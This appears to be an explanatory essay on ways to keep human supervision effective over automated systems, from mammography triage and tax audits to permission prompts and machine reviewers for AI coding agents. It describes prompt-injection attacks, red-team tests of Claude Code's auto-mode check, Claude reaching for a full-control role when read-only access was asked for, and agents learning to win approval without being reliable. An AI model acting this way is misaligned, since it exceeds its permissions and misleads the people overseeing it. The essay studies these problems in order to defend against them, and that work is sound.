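The best-tested way to restore supervision is to let software choose which cases people examine most closely. Researchers have tested other remedies in smaller trials or not at all, and few trials have measured whether a remedy helped people prevent more harm.

### Sending people the risky cases

Reading mammograms is repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in Germany who interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

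*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

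The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the researchers told them to read the image before turning on the marks.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
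| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, matters most for supervision because it includes the cancers that radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that this rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result meets the standard the researchers set in advance, which was to rule out a rise of more than 20%. It does not show that the rate fell, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a reduction.

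Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding them early could still help, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the extra cancers make another of the trial's results harder to interpret, that screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Even if 93 cancers had appeared between screenings in both groups, the extra 76 would have raised the share to 78.4%.

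The trial tested a cautious form of delegation, in which the software decided whether a mammogram needed a second reader but a radiologist still looked at every one. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final analysis, said the results did not support replacing radiologists. The radiologists also kept using their own judgement. The researchers told them to recall women with the highest scores for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

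The trial can't show which part of the procedure found the extra cancers. Besides the marks, the scores may have helped because radiologists could see from them where cancer was more common, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly for this reason. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and the trial covered a single round of screening with one AI system, so it could not show whether their skills would fade over the years.

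Ordinary screening elsewhere also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 7.0 without it in Denmark, and 6.7 and 5.7 in Germany. These comparisons were not randomized, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

The benefits agency could not simply copy MASAI, because its staff do not read every claim. If it sent reviewers only the risky claims, nobody would read the rest, and MASAI did not test that arrangement.

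### Checking some cases at random

An organisation that checks only the cases its software flags as risky learns nothing about the others. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore audits a small random sample of taxpayers, in addition to the much larger number it selects for other reasons.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of choosing tax audits, using records of random IRS audits from 2006 to 2014. Every taxpayer in the data had already been audited, so the researchers could calculate what each method would have found. Each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and also had to estimate the average underpayment among all taxpayers, including those it had not selected.

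| How the method chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| By lottery, with better odds for risky returns | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% |

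Purely random audits found less than a third as much money and bothered more people who owed little or nothing. The lottery found almost as much as choosing only the riskiest returns. Every return had a known chance of selection, so the researchers could correct for the higher chances given to risky ones. For example, a return with a one in ten chance counts as ten similar returns.

The last column shows the error that remains after averaging many repetitions, but a tax authority gets only one. Individual estimates from the lottery typically missed by about 31%, compared with about 19% for those from the riskiest returns. However, the estimates from the riskiest returns tended to be wrong in the same direction. Combining several years of data would reduce the scatter in the lottery's estimates but would not remove this consistent error.

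Random audits can also show whether an organisation is looking for the right thing. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the agency does not record race. They inferred race from names and neighbourhoods, then used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit among people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers.

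If the IRS had aimed to find as much underpaid tax as possible, it would have audited Black claimants at lower rates than other claimants. Much of the racial disparity in audit rates came from its decision to look for wrongly claimed credits instead. Ordinary audits could not have shown this, because they cover only the people the selection rule chose.

At the benefits agency, reviewers might spend 10% of their time on random files from the 18,200 that the risk score ranks low. In the earlier example, those files contain 40 errors, so reading 180 of them a day would catch only about one error every four days. But if a new fault raised the number of errors in those files to 400, the reviewers would catch two or three a day, and somebody would notice the change.

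### Planting errors and returning the work

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so some organisations add errors deliberately. Software in many airport X-ray machines inserts images of weapons or bombs into pictures of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. This makes threats seem more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms.

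Planting errors also lets the agency measure its reviewers' detection rate. Suppose its software makes mistakes in 0.05% of cases, so the five reviewers together open about one wrong decision a day. If the agency plants 18 more each day, which adds 18 minutes of reading, it will have 360 results after 20 working days. That is enough to estimate the detection rate to within about five percentage points. The agency has to remove the planted errors before they affect anyone's payments.

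Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that staff who miss a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that such testing is also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. Staff may learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Planted errors also test only for faults that somebody has already thought of.

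A different remedy is to have people do the machine's work from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports a test of this in a flight simulation like Parasuraman's earlier ones. Over three half-hour sessions, an automatic system watched the engines while participants did other tasks. In the middle of the second session, the researchers gave the engine task back to everyone in one group for ten minutes, and in another group only to people whose monitoring was poor. Both arrangements made people better at noticing the automatic system's failures.

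Ten minutes out of 90 is a small amount of time to give up. At the agency, each reviewer could spend an hour a week deciding about 20 claims without seeing the software's answers. This would give them practice, and comparing their decisions with the software's would provide an independent check on both. But it would not help much with judging the routes.

### Making people decide first

People who see a machine's answer first may lean towards it. Asking them to record their own answer beforehand makes any disagreement visible. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which can reduce overreliance on AI, according to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Mitchell and colleagues cite that experiment as early evidence that people may dislike systems designed this way. MASAI used a partial version, in which radiologists saw the AI's risk score, then read the image, then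 saw the AI's marks.

The main drawback is the extra time. If the agency's reviewers have to decide each claim before they see the software's answer, they might need three minutes a claim instead of one, and would get through 600 a day instead of 1,800. Even if they then caught every error in the files they read, they would catch more than before only if they had been catching less than a third. At the 60% assumed earlier, they would catch fewer errors overall. Deciding first therefore makes more sense for a few serious cases than for all of them.

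It also requires a question that the reviewer can answer alone. Nobody can work out the best route through 20 addresses before looking at the software's, but a supervisor could write down how long a reasonable route should take, and would then at least not be using the software's figure as the standard.

### Showing what an action would do

A permission prompt usually describes only the agent's next step, which can look harmless even when its result is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice data into report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, so even a careful reader could approve the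 request.

In a simulated task, 80 volunteers approved or refused prepared requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
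| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last kind of prompt stated that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice data and would send it to the auditor, but not whether this was forbidden. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the effect could be due to chance, since the true difference could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four more.

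The fuller prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short one, and volunteers found them considerably more demanding. Someone who answers 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes with the fuller prompts instead of 27 with the short one. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had little chance to get used to approving harmless ones. In ordinary work, people might stop reading the statement of effects just as they stop reading other prompts.

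Hossain and colleagues also used the program behind these statements to block actions automatically. In tests with two AI agents, forbidden actions went ahead in 13 of 240 runs under attack, down from 110 without the program. The agents completed 206 of 240 harmless runs, down from 214. But the program needs a full record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing and the program blocked anything it could not assess, the share of harmless runs completed fell to 76.7%.

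### Stopping errors in time

A delay gives people time to object before a decision takes effect. The benefits agency could warn claimants two weeks before stopping their payments. Someone whose file contains another person's wages could then say so, although the agency would have to recover two more weeks of payments from people whose claims should have ended. A delay achieves nothing if people never see the warning, as happened with many of Michigan's fraud questionnaires.

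A limit can stop a machine before anyone understands what is wrong. If software had enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit, it could have stopped most of the trading while staff looked for the cause.

Stock exchanges apply the same idea to whole markets. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. They would not have helped Knight, because the market as a whole barely moved that morning.

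It is hard to tell how much such pauses help, because nobody can observe the same crash without one. They may increase selling if traders rush to sell before the pause. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days, when its regulator concluded that they had drawn prices towards the threshold for a pause.

The benefits agency could set a limit so that once the software has stopped twice as many payments as usual in a day, any further stops are held. This would catch the faulty update that stops 2,000 payments at once, but not an error that affects three claimants a day for years. It would also fail if managers wanted the increase. Robodebt's roughly fiftyfold increase in reviews would have exceeded any sensible limit, but the officials in charge would have raised it.

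When the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user, according to Anthropic. If no user is available, the program ends. At the false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the check would mistakenly block 20 out of about 5,000 actions on average, so the limit should rarely interrupt harmless work unless mistakes come in clusters.

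Being able to undo a decision reduces the need to stop it beforehand. Auto mode lets an agent edit files within a project without any check, because programmers normally keep a record of every change and can review it later. It checks actions outside the project, where there may be no such record. A stopped benefit payment is harder to undo, because sending the money late does not reverse what the claimant lost in the meantime.

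### The case for machine reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a program checks Claude's actions, the default for many Claude Code users. The best argument for this is that the realistic alternative is a person clicking through prompts, like the testers who blocked about 14% of dangerous commands. A program doesn't get tired and can check every action. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The program blocked the attempt because the role didn't match the request.

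The check has two stages. A fast filter blocks any action that looks doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage then reconsiders the blocked actions, which reduces mistaken blocks to 0.4% but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot affect its decision.

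Anthropic also let Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attack the check. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work over two weeks. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the check again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%.

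The 7% miss rate covers both new attacks and ones that Anthropic had used to improve the check, so it could exaggerate the progress. Of the new attacks, the improved check caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the original check also missed 12% of the new attacks, the improved one missed about 8%, so the improvement seems to extend to attacks that weren't used to make it. Neither figure shows how often the check misses danger in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

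In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the check, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models themselves provided almost all of the protection. The test gives better evidence for OpenAI's machine reviewer, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%.

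### The case for designing around people

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. Users must follow a long stream of actions while doing their own work, and they get fewer chances to practise the skills they need to judge those actions. The researchers want developers to treat people's attention and skill as design requirements, as important as what the agent can do. Besides planting errors and having people decide first, they recommend enforced breaks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output.

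Their most original worry is that future agents could become better at winning approval without becoming more reliable. If developers train agents on user approvals as evidence of good work, a tired user who approves a confident summary teaches the agent to write more of them. Independently checking a sample of approvals before training on them would reduce this danger.

Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiment, and the evidence for their argument is uneven. Experiments have repeatedly shown that attention falls when people monitor automation, but the studies of colonoscopy give only weak evidence that experienced people lose their skills. Mitchell and colleagues expect their remedies to work best together, but nobody has tested the combination.

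Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people should also stay involved because only the user knows what the user wants. Even a perfect program could not tell whether "fix this bug" includes permission to change a shared database if the user never said. Anthropic's results support this. In most of the missed cases it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

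Wang and colleagues also note that 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined in April 2026 used approval prompts, and none relied on an AI alone to judge what the user intended. Anthropic's decision four months later weakens this argument from industry practice. Their suggestion that people can turn what they want into a rule is more durable. If a user allows an agent to read files only in one folder, an ordinary program can enforce that every time, so nobody has to approve each file.

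Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for things that need no judgement, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the two sides disagree mainly about the many routine approvals in between. For these, the evidence favours the machine over people as they usually work, but nobody has compared it with rested reviewers who see only a few requests, each with a clear statement of its effects. With the best prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 76% of unsafe requests. The volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the testers' 14%, but it suggests that people can do much better than the testers did.

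### Who checks the checker

People can supervise a machine reviewer by checking samples of its decisions, but random samples work badly when danger is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous and the reviewer approves 11% of those. An auditor would then have to read about 9,000 approved actions to find a dangerous one. Planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers, shows much faster how often the reviewer misses danger. Random samples are still useful for finding kinds of danger that nobody thought to plant.

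A machine reviewer also adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the machine it reviews. The check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, so the agent and its reviewer could share a developer and much of their training. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer removes one way for errors to spread between them, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that both learned in training.

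Anthropic's figures are weak evidence of such shared errors. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. However, the real cases may have been harder, and 17% of 52 is only about nine misses. A better test would give the same actions to reviewers from different developers and count how often they all approved a dangerous one.

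Random samples and planted errors both require someone to judge which decisions were wrong. This is hardest when experts disagree about the right answer, because a machine reviewer whose choices differ from theirs may sometimes be right.

An organisation can sometimes check a machine's decisions by waiting for the outcome. If it uses a machine to choose between research proposals, for example, it could also fund some of the rejected ones and compare the results years later. The benefits agency cannot check this way whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment, so adding a machine reviewer would give it a second opinion without showing which opinion was right.
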